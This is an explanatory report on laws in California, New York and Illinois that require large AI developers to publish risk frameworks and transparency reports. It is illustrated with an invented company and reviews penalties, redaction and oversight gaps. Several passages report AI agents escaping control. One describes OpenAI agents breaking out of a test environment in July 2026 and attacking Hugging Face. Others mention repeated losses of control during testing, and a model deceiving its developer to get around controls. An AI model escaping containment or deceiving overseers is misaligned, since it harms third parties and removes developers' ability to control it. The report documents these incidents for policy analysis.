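# Public disclosure of AI risk frameworks: what the law requires, how disclosures are recorded and who reads them

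## What a risk framework is and how publishing one became a duty

A risk framework is a document in which a company that builds advanced AI models explains how it looks for severe risks from those models and what it will do if it finds them. These are risks such as models helping people make biological weapons, carrying out automated attacks on critical computer systems, or escaping their developer's control. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy; OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has the Preparedness Framework; and Google DeepMind has the Frontier Safety Framework. California's legislature chose the term "frontier AI framework", while the European Union's code of practice for AI models uses "Safety and Security Framework".

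Companies began publishing these documents voluntarily in 2023. California now requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. New York and Illinois have passed laws with different terms, and companies that sign the European code take on similar duties. The state laws concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Their central term is catastrophic risk, roughly a foreseeable risk that such a model contributes to mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage in a single incident.

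### An invented example

Suppose a company called Larkspur publishes a framework with one rule about biology. Larkspur will treat a model as dangerous if it substantially helps someone with a science degree but no laboratory training make a known pathogen. This rule sets a threshold, a level of capability at which a model requires stated safeguards. To make the threshold testable, Larkspur counts it as reached if people using the model get at least twice as many steps of a laboratory plan right as people using only a search engine.

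Before its next release, Larkspur recruits sixty science graduates and splits them into two groups, one using a search engine and the other using the model. Both groups get the same planning task, with a harmless organism standing in for the pathogen. Larkspur turns off the model's refusals of dangerous questions for the test, since a model that declines to answer looks less capable than it is. The search-engine group gets 20% of the steps right and the model group gets 45%, so the model has reached the threshold.

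Larkspur's framework now calls for two safeguards: filters that block such questions, and tighter security around the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A thief who stole the weights could run the model without any filter. Outside testers then spend two weeks trying to get past the filters, and the framework allows a release only if none of them obtains a complete plan. One tester does, so Larkspur holds the model back, repairs the filter and repeats the test. Nobody succeeds the second time, and the company releases the model.

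Larkspur published the rule before the test, so anyone who later learns the two percentages can check its decision. If Larkspur had promised only to watch for "substantial help", it would have decided for itself whether the same result qualified, and no outsider could have shown that it broke its promise.

Most real thresholds are closer to that looser wording. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, quotes many of them. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic set one threshold at the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and use weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI's equivalent is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, measured against the tools available in 2021. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds as leaving room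 for judgement while the science of testing is young. xAI and the coding company Magic rely more on numerical benchmarks. Microsoft has a point, since a number fixed too early may measure the wrong thing, but thresholds that give a company flexibility are also harder for others to check.

### What the published frameworks contain

METR found nine elements that recur across the twelve frameworks in its December 2025 edition.

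| Element | What the developer sets out | Frameworks with it, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of ability that would pose severe risk | 9 |
| Security of model weights | Protection against theft of the model | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | Measures against misuse of a released model | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | When it will hold back a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | When it will stop building a model | 8 |
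| Full elicitation | Testing that does not underestimate the model | 7 |
| Timing of evaluations | When and how often it will test | 9 |
| Accountability | Internal and external oversight | 12 |
| Updates | How it will revise the framework | 12 |

Every company promises safeguards, oversight and revision. Fewer make commitments that could stop a release, and fewest say they intend to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. That intention matters because the other commitments can depend on the test results. If Larkspur had tested its model with refusals switched on, its graduates might have scored 25% with it, and the threshold, the safeguards and the release rule would never have applied.

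METR counted whether a framework covers an element, not how well. The frameworks also address different risks, so a count of companies that have one groups together quite different documents. The most common concerns are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend), while Meta's framework covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. Cohere, a Canadian developer, writes mainly about malware, child sexual exploitation, insecure code and illegal discrimination, which is closer to ordinary product safety.

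METR introduced the idea of AI risk frameworks in 2023 and offers to help companies write them, which means it is not a detached observer. But it prints the passages behind its comparisons, so readers can check the wording themselves.

### From a voluntary practice to a promise

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. METR's online index, *Published company policies*, lists nine versions of it, from 1.0 to 3.4. METR first compared such policies in August 2024, when it had three to compare.

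By then many more companies had promised one. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to voluntary commitments. The companies included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Samsung, the French developer Mistral and China's Zhipu. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in the policy archive AGORA, committed each company to publish a framework on severe risks before the next summit, which France held in February 2025. The companies agreed to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable and to explain how they had chosen them. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep its risks below those thresholds.

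Several provisions of the Seoul text resemble what legislators later wrote into law. A company that changed its approach was to publicly explain why. It could withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society, but it was still to share that information with "trusted actors" such as its home government. It was also to explain what role, if any, outsiders played in assessing its framework and whether the company followed it. The text contained no penalty and named no body to check compliance.

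Four more companies joined later, and twelve of the twenty had published a framework by December 2025. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by an international group of experts, counted at least twelve companies with frameworks in its November update, more than double the number at the start of that year. Nearly all of that growth came around the French summit. METR already counted twelve in its March 2025 edition, and the number was the same nine months later.

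METR's count of twelve, from December 2025, still appears to be the latest industry-wide figure. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent but covers only nine companies, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, graded on evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published and updated frameworks. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had none, and the institute urged Mistral to publish a full one.

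### Why California chose disclosure

California's first attempt to regulate these risks went well beyond publication. Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training a model, build in a means of shutting it down and hire outside auditors. It would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, points out that the bill would also have imposed duties on auditors and on companies that supply computing power.

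Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost when smaller ones might be as dangerous. He wanted rules that were based on evidence and could keep pace with the technology. His objection to the selection criteria explains little of what followed, because the law he signed a year later also selects models by computing power. That law differed from the bill in how much it required of the companies that build the models.

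Newsom then turned to three academic and policy leaders, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, whose working group delivered its findings in June 2025. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any bill. It proposed a "trust but verify" approach, relying on what developers know about their own models and having others check it.

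Bommasani and colleagues began with the observation that developers know the most about what their models can do but had shared little of it. In a 2024 transparency index, major developers averaged 47% for openness about risks and 31% for openness about what they did to reduce them. The writers then turned to two industries in which withholding such knowledge had done harm. Tobacco companies confirmed the dangers of smoking in their own research while paying for campaigns to cast doubt on them, and the first federal warning, in 1966, was a single line on the packet. Oil companies modelled global warming fairly accurately from the 1960s to the 1980s but told the public that the science was uncertain. The writers said they were not ascribing the same motives to AI companies, many of which had called for transparency themselves. The comparison supports the more modest point that a company studying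 the dangers of its own product has commercial reasons to keep the results to itself.

Bommasani and colleagues favored starting with disclosure, though they had no objection in principle to technical rules. They cite building codes, which fix the height of a stair to the half inch without preventing construction. But those codes came out of long trial and error, and there was no comparable experience with testing AI models. Disclosure was a way to build that experience, since a state that can see what developers do is better able to judge whether it needs to demand more. Disclosure also seemed to require little extra work, because companies already produce much of the information for their own use. Bommasani and colleagues also hoped that if customers and critics could compare safety practices, companies would compete to improve them.

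The same writers also explain why disclosure alone is not enough. Publication does not repair any harm, and some scholars warn of "transparency washing", in which pursuing openness replaces substantive change. The tobacco case also suggests that publication has limits, since the companies confused the public even after independent researchers had published strong evidence. Bommasani and colleagues therefore called transparency necessary but insufficient, and paired it with third-party testing, whistleblower protection and a concrete plan for analysing what companies disclose.

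California legislators did more to require disclosure than to require verification. Senate Bill 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for the bill's final hearing, describes a "very light-touch approach" that prescribes no particular standards. It also lists what the bill's supporters gave up in response to opposition, including independent audits from 2030. The evidence seemed to favour disclosure, and a bill centred on it could pass.

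The legislature also turned the voluntary practice into a duty because it judged that not all major developers reported in a way that was "consistent and sufficient". Lawmakers gave this reason in the findings at the head of the statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), where they also credited those developers with making frameworks an industry best practice. Scott Wiener, the bill's author, said in a press release on the California Senate website that the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments" to create a level playing field.

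Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, explain that the state does not tell a company which methods to adopt but requires it to follow the ones it sets out. (Singer was a lead writer of the California Report.) Each developer therefore writes much of the standard the state will hold it to. A competitor that promises to exercise careful judgement takes on less legal risk than Larkspur, whose numerical threshold gives the state something much more definite to enforce.

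### Three documents and their readers

The framework is one of three documents a reader will meet. It sets out the company's general method and applies to all its frontier models. A second document describes what the developer tested on a single model, what it found and which safeguards it applied. California calls this a transparency report. A developer may meet the duty to publish one with a system card, the longer report that many companies already publish with a new model. In Larkspur's case, the twofold rule belongs in the framework, and the 20% and 45% figures belong in the report on the model.

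The third document is a confidential filing to an authority. If Larkspur's engineers use a powerful model internally for months before the company sells access to it, the risks of that use concern the state too. California therefore requires large developers to send summaries of their assessments of such risks to its Office of Emergency Services.

This division reflects the different needs of the documents' potential readers. According to Bommasani and colleagues, officials can use them to decide what AI to buy, to design better policy, and to direct scarce enforcement resources. Customers that build products on a model need to know which dangers the developer has dealt with and which they must handle themselves.

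A company's staff are expected to follow its risk framework, and they can also appeal to it when they object to a decision. Bommasani and colleagues observed that a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law, so an employee who objected had a weak case. If the law requires the company to follow its framework, the employee can report the breach as a legal violation.

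Researchers and journalists can compare one company's framework with another's, or one version with the next. They are the main reason to publish frameworks instead of filing everything with a regulator. Bommasani and colleagues argued that governments have limited resources and that academics, reporters, civil society groups and ordinary citizens are often the first to notice harm from a technology. Most of the public will probably learn about these documents through the work of such readers.

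This report tracks what companies have done under these duties using a single unit, the *disclosure event*. A disclosure event is a dated act by which a developer gives the public or an authority a framework, a change to it or a report made under it. Anthropic's publication of version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026 was a disclosure event, as was each later revision, and confidential filings also count. The term excludes a chief executive's speech about safety and a test whose results stay inside the company.

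## California: what must be published, when, and what may be withheld

Most of California's publication duties are in section 22757.12 of its Business and Professions Code. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) added that section, along with others that define its terms, create confidential channels to the state and set the penalties. The duties took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

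### Who has to publish

The act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers must count the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower material), reinforcement learning (training that rewards better answers) or other material modification. Suppose Larkspur, the invented company, uses 0.8 × 10^26 operations on the first run and 0.3 × 10^26 on reinforcement learning. Its model is a frontier model because the total is 1.1 × 10^26, even though neither stage alone exceeds the threshold. JD Supra's *California SB 53*, a compliance guide, therefore advises companies to list every model they have trained, fine-tuned or modified and to estimate the total computing used for each.

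A company that has trained or begun to train a frontier model is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

California's test counts revenue from any source, so it treats a small laboratory owned by a big retailer as a large developer but leaves out a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and few sales. Anthropic has proposed a federal test that would include the second laboratory if it spent enough on AI research. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the rules would apply to developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion.

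The two groups have quite different duties under the act.

| Duty | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework and follow it | No | Yes |
| Publish basic facts about each new frontier model | Yes | Yes |
| Publish summaries of its risk assessments | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
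| Avoid false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid false statements about following its framework | No | Yes |
| Face the act's civil penalties | No | Yes |

Smaller frontier developers must publish a report on each new model, but the penalty clause covers only large developers.

The location of a company's offices probably matters little to whether the act applies. Another analysis on JD Supra notes that the act is not expressly limited to developers based in California. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* goes further, reading it to cover any developer whose models Californians can use.

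### What the framework must describe

A framework under the act deals only with catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

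The definition excludes harm from information that is publicly available in similar form from a source other than an AI model. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and a fall in share prices does not count as property damage. A company can therefore meet its duty without mentioning discrimination, mass manipulation or harm that builds up over thousands of small incidents.

Within those limits, a large developer must describe its approach to ten matters:

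1. using national and international standards and accepted industry practice;
2. setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing whether a model has reached them;
3. applying safeguards in response to the results;
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company;
5. using outside parties to assess risks and safeguards;
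6. revising the framework, including what prompts a revision and how much a model must change before it needs a new transparency report;
7. protecting unreleased model weights from tampering and theft;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. making sure that its own organisation carries out these processes;
10. managing risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

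Companies were already covering most of this list voluntarily. But the act does not require three of the nine elements that METR found in the 2025 frameworks: conditions for withholding a release, conditions for stopping a model's development, and a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities in testing.

The act also sets no minimum for any of the ten items. The California State Assembly's committee analysis describes the bill as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. On that reading, a company could answer the fifth item by stating that it uses no outside assessors.

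A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework, and it can face a penalty for breaking its own rules even if nobody is harmed. How much this constrains the company depends on what it wrote. For example, Larkspur could satisfy the fourth item by saying that a committee reviews the test results before every release. It would then break the law if it released a model without convening the committee, but not if it released a model that had failed every test, as long as the committee had reviewed the results and the framework contained no rule against the release.

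The company must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate", so it may decide that no changes are needed. If it makes a material modification, it must publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days. The act does not define "material", so the company first decides whether a change qualifies, and the Attorney General could dispute that decision in court.

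### What the transparency report must contain

Every frontier developer owes the public a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report must appear before the deployment or at the same time. Seven items are compulsory for all of them:

- the developer's website;
- a way for people to contact the developer;
- the model's release date;
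- the languages it supports;
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images;
- its intended uses;
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use.

A company could compile these items quickly, and none of them concerns danger. Only large developers must provide more substantive information. They must summarise the catastrophic risk assessments they carried out under their framework, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps they took to fulfil the framework for that model.

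These summaries let an outsider check a particular release against the general document, as one watchdog did with OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. However, the act requires only summaries. Larkspur would have to report that it tested its model on biology and what it found, but it could reasonably argue that "the model did not reach our threshold" summarises the result, even without the 20% and 45% scores that would let a reader check the arithmetic.

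The act lets companies publish the required information in a system card or another larger document. Companies therefore do not have to write a second report on the same model, but readers may have to search a long technical document for a few required paragraphs.

The developer also has some control over when a report is due, because it decides when a model has changed enough to need new disclosures. It explains how it decides this in the sixth item of its framework. A company that updates a model every few weeks could set a high threshold and publish rarely, but it would have to make the threshold public.

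Under the act, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Using the model inside the company does not count as deployment, and neither does lending it to an outside laboratory mainly for evaluation. A developer therefore does not have to publish a transparency report for a model it uses only internally, however capable the model is.

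### A change on 1 March and a release on 10 March

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 Larkspur raises its biology threshold from a twofold advantage over a search engine to a threefold one. Users of its new model scored 45% in the test, against 20% for the search-engine group, a ratio of 2.25. The model reaches the old threshold but not the new one, so on 10 March Larkspur releases it without the filters and tighter security that its framework requires for models that reach the threshold.

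| Date | What the act requires of Larkspur |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | Nothing yet; the 30 days for publishing the change begin |
| 10 March 2027 | The transparency report must be public by the time the model is available |
| 31 March 2027 | Last day to publish the modified framework and its justification |
| 15 April 2027 | Next summary of internal-use risks goes to the state, if the last one went on 15 January and Larkspur keeps to the three-month schedule |
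| 1 March 2028 | Next yearly review, if the March 2027 change was part of a full review |
| 10 March 2032 | Larkspur may discard anything it redacted from the transparency report, counting five years from publication |

Because of the order of the two publication deadlines, Larkspur's website may for up to three weeks show a report that places the model below the threshold alongside a framework that places it above. An attentive reader would conclude that the company had broken its own rule.

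This reader could be right. The act requires a company to publish its framework and comply with it, but no provision settles which version binds the company between a change and its publication. Larkspur would argue that it had already adopted the new threshold. The state could answer that a company must follow the framework the public can read, and that the 30 days are meant for completing paperwork, not for making releases under an unpublished rule. Larkspur can avoid the dispute by publishing the new version on 1 March.

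The order of events also makes the change hard to trace after 31 March. Larkspur must justify the change, but it need not publish a comparison of the two texts, and it may take the old one down. Someone who visits the site in April will find a threefold threshold, a model that falls below it, and Larkspur's justification. If Larkspur describes the change as "refining our biology threshold in light of experience", only a saved copy of the old page would show that the previous threshold was twofold and that the new model would have failed it.

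### No filing, no register and no archive

The act requires a company to publish its framework and transparency reports on its own website, but not to file them with any state office. A state official who wants to read a framework therefore goes to the same page as everyone else. The act does not create a public register of frameworks or a list of the companies that must publish one, and it does not require anyone to keep old versions online.

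Posting a framework on a website costs the company little, and readers can see it immediately. It also means that the state and the public have the same document. But anyone who wants to know whether a company published on time, or what its framework said a year ago, has to rely on the company's own archive or on copies someone else happened to save.

### What a company may withhold

A developer may remove information from a published document when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety, or the national security of the United States, or to comply with federal or state law. The developer must describe in the published version what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those same concerns permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

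If Larkspur removed the list of phrases that its filter blocks, it might write, "We have removed the filter's trigger terms because publishing them would help people avoid it." A reader would then know that the filter works partly by matching terms and could judge whether the reason is good. No official approves the redaction beforehand or receives the full text. The five-year rule preserves evidence for any later investigation.

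The grounds for redaction are broad, especially trade secrets, since a company could present much of its testing method as commercially valuable. The word "necessary" narrows them somewhat, and a company that blacked out a page without explanation would break the rule. But companies seldom need to redact, because the act requires an approach and summaries, which they can write in general terms that leave out sensitive details. The text doesn't treat such an omission as a redaction, so the company need not describe or retain what it left out.

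### What goes confidentially to the state

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates disaster response, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. They must do this every three months unless they tell the office in writing that they will follow another reasonable schedule.

These summaries cover models that the public may not know about. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. One of the two models involved had not been released to the public, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. An unreleased model has no transparency report. Any information the developer must give the state about it before an accident would be in the summary of internal-use risks.

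The act keeps these summaries more secret than anything else it covers. The office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from the California Public Records Act, under which citizens can request government documents. The act authorises the office to share incident reports and employees' reports with lawmakers, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but this authorisation does not cover the internal-use summaries. The act also requires the office to review developers' incident reports, but does not require it to review the summaries.

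Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the same office, through a separate process, within 15 days. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert a suitable authority. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. If a model escapes its developer's control but hurts nobody and does limited damage, the event counts only if the model deceived the developer to get around the developer's controls. The deception must also have occurred outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

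Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, an undated guide for company lawyers, reported that the office had not yet released its official reporting system and was directing companies to the contact details on its website. From 1 January 2027, the office must publish a yearly report that combines and anonymises information about incidents. No such report will cover the internal-use summaries, so the public will not learn even how many companies sent one.

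### False statements and penalties

The act bars all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage that risk. It also bars large developers from making such statements about whether they are carrying out or complying with their frameworks. Both bans extend beyond the documents that the law requires, so they could apply to a blog post or an interview as well as to a system card.

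A company has a defence if its statement was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose Larkspur announces that no tester got past its filters, when in fact one did. Larkspur has no defence if it knew, but it probably has one if the tester never told anyone. If Larkspur had declined to look at its own test results, sincerely believing the statement would not help.

A large developer faces a penalty if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a banned statement, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own framework. The penalty can be up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can sue for it, though customers, competitors and advocacy groups can complain.

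The maximum penalty is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in just over $500 million, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. The act does not explain whether a framework that stays off the website for two months is one violation or a separate violation each day. The vetoed Senate Bill 1047 was much harsher. According to the law firm ZwillGen, it would have set penalties as a percentage of computing costs. The bad publicity of a lawsuit may well cost a large company more than the maximum fine under the current act.

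### Models below the threshold

Whether a company needs a framework depends on its size, but whether a model needs a transparency report depends on the total computing used to train it. Many leading models may not need a report. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with under 10^26 operations. Kaplan added that public estimates of their training computing had typically been too high.

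The figure would put most of the year's Claude models outside the reporting duty only if it covers all the training the statute counts, from the first run to the last round of reinforcement learning. If it covers only the first run, reinforcement learning could push some of them over the legal threshold, as it did for Larkspur's model at 1.1 × 10^26.

The statutory total also includes the computing used for modifications that a developer makes to "a preceding foundation model", which complicates the count for companies that release models in quick succession. Suppose Larkspur trains one model with 0.9 × 10^26 operations and makes its successor by training the same model further, with another 0.2 × 10^26. Neither figure alone reaches the threshold, but under the statute the successor's total is 1.1 × 10^26 and Larkspur owes a report. The definition does not mention other computing that goes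 into a model, such as failed experiments or running an older model to generate training data. A company that leaves those out can fairly argue that it is following the text.

If a model is under the threshold by the statute's own count, the developer does not have to publish a transparency report on it or cover it in the framework. The act encourages but does not require reports of critical safety incidents involving the model. Anthropic remains a large frontier developer as long as it has trained any frontier model, and "most" implies that some of its models were above the threshold. It may also keep publishing system cards for the smaller ones voluntarily.

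In the act's whistleblower provisions, the definition of catastrophic risk refers to foundation models of any size. Staff at a frontier developer who are responsible for managing these risks would therefore be protected if they reported a serious danger from a model below the 10^26-operation threshold, even though the company did not have to publish anything about that model.

Outsiders cannot reliably tell which models are exempt, because a developer need not publish a model's computing total or declare that it falls below the threshold. If a company released a powerful model without a report, a reader could not tell whether the company had broken the law or the model was exempt.

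Kaplan's figures also cast doubt on forecasts that the law will cover a growing number of models. Mondaq, writing after Illinois passed its law in July 2026, reported that only a handful of models exceeded 10^26 operations but that analysts expected about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If outside estimates for Claude have been too high, those for other models may be too. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, which let a developer build a stronger model with the same amount of computing. As long as that continues, some models below a fixed threshold will be more capable than the models that exceeded it when lawmakers chose it.

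The legislature expected to revisit the threshold. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and of the two kinds of developer. It has to consider whether companies can tell in advance that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can verify this, which outsiders cannot do at present. The department can only recommend changes, so changing the threshold will take another act of the legislature. An earlier version of the bill gave the Attorney General power to make rules, but the final version replaced that power with these recommendations, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains.

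### Whether anyone checks

The most common criticism of the law concerns what happens after a company publishes. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and argues that the Attorney General will have to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and suspicion. The group also quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

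The act's text supports the criticism. It does not assign any official to read the frameworks, give inspectors a right to enter a company or examine a model, or give outside auditors a role. Illinois has since added yearly audits to a law modelled on California's.

Supporters reply that detailed rules would soon be out of date. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of the law's implementation for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which regulating too early may entrench ineffective policies and waiting may leave the public exposed. The study presents SB 53 as a way out, because the law lets companies design their own practices while generating evidence for later policy. The writing group is close to its subject. Singer was also a lead writer of the California Report, and since working on the study, one member of the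 group has joined Anthropic and another has joined the Office of Emergency Services.

The 10^26 threshold gives their argument some support. It is the only exact technical number in the law's definition of a frontier model, and within a year of the law taking effect it may already exclude models that advanced the frontier. If the legislature had also fixed the tests that companies must run, those might have become outdated just as quickly.

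But the argument is about who should write the standards, while the critics complain that nobody checks whether companies meet them. An auditor could check that Larkspur ran the test it promised and reported the scores accurately, without the state deciding what a good test looks like. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues accept part of this. They call SB 53 a "critical first step" and want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

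They also treat the law's coverage and the level of detail in frameworks as choices California still has to make, and expect the early choices to shape how the state manages risk for years. The act leaves officials little room to make these choices. No agency can change the size tests, and none has a general power to specify what an adequate framework contains. The Attorney General could argue in court that a vague framework is not a "compliant document", and a judge's ruling would then set a minimum. Otherwise, companies decide how much detail to include.

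California used subpoenas to seek unpublished information from OpenAI in the state's first major case against an AI developer over loss of control. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53, although the complaint does allege that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies. Bonta's office says that OpenAI told it of more than 80 times the company lost control of agents during testing, but otherwise supplied little beyond public material and redacted messages. OpenAI disputes this account. A spokesperson told CBS News that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem and had engaged constructively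 with the Attorney General, and that the suit singled it out over something every major laboratory had found.

SB 53 leaves companies to set their own standards. On 18 November Newsom published recommendations that would have the state set baseline standards and require developers to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment, as reported in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). California had already enacted two related laws, one setting up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems and the other a state registry of AI auditors. The recommendations are not yet law. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, reports that they go to the legislature, which returns on 7 December, and that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to pursue them.

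## New York and Illinois: filings with the state and outside audits

New York and Illinois copied most of California's law, often word for word. They share its definitions of a frontier model, a large frontier developer and catastrophic risk, its list of ten matters a framework must address, and its rules on transparency reports and redactions. A company can therefore write one framework for all three states. The additions mostly address gaps that critics found in California's law. Both states require large developers to register, which gives the public an official list of the companies that have to publish. Illinois also requires them to pay an outside auditor to check whether they kept their promises.

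New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, was stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to amend it, and she signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The original bill set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The amendment cut both by 90%, to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, which summarizes the earlier version, also lists a yearly independent audit and a duty to let state officials see unredacted safety protocols, neither of which is in the final text.

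### Registering in New York

From 1 January 2027, the New York State Senate's amendment to the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York, even in part, unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the state's costs. The developer files the statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers.

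The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) lists what the statement must contain. The company must give every name it does business under, the addresses of its headquarters and its New York offices, and three contacts, the first of whom answers official questions about the act. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the information changes materially.

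The company must also disclose its owners. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or has held that much in the previous five years, while a publicly traded one must list only owners of 50% or more. If Larkspur were private and had four investors with about 10% each, it would have to name all four, but after a stock market listing it would probably have nobody to name.

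None of these items concerns safety, although the office can require other information in the statement. The list of companies that have filed, which the office must publish, is more useful to outsiders. California has no such list, so readers there have to guess which companies must publish a framework. By filing in New York, a company in effect acknowledges that it is a large frontier developer. However, the list will not show which of a company's models the act covers, and it will omit any company that should have filed but did not.

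The department divides the cost of running the program among the large developers "in pro rata shares", without specifying whether the shares are equal or depend on size. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report, puts the state's budget for implementing the act at $10.4 million. If the department recovered that sum equally from five companies, each would pay about $2.1 million, which is roughly twice the maximum penalty for a first violation but only about 0.4% of revenue for the smallest company the rule covers.

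A developer that fails to file, or files false information, faces a separate penalty of $1,000 a day. The office can impose it after a hearing, without waiting for the Attorney General to sue. The sum is trivial for such companies, but the act also forbids them to operate a frontier model without a current statement. The penalty clause refers to a "large frontier model", a term the act never defines, and a company might try to exploit this drafting flaw.

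### How much detail New York can demand

California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each of the ten matters, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. A framework that covered outside testing in one general sentence might satisfy California's law, but New York's Attorney General would have a stronger argument in court that it did not comply with New York's.

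The office can also make regulations to carry out the act, a power that California's legislature removed from its own bill. Under the act, the office "may consider" further reporting or publication requirements, including requirements to provide information about the aftermath of a safety incident and to send frameworks to the office. As the law stands, a company in New York publishes its framework on its own website, as in California, and files no copy with the state. If the office required copies, the state would have a dated set of every version. A company might object that the act lets the office consider such a requirement but not impose it, though the office's general power to make regulations weakens that objection.

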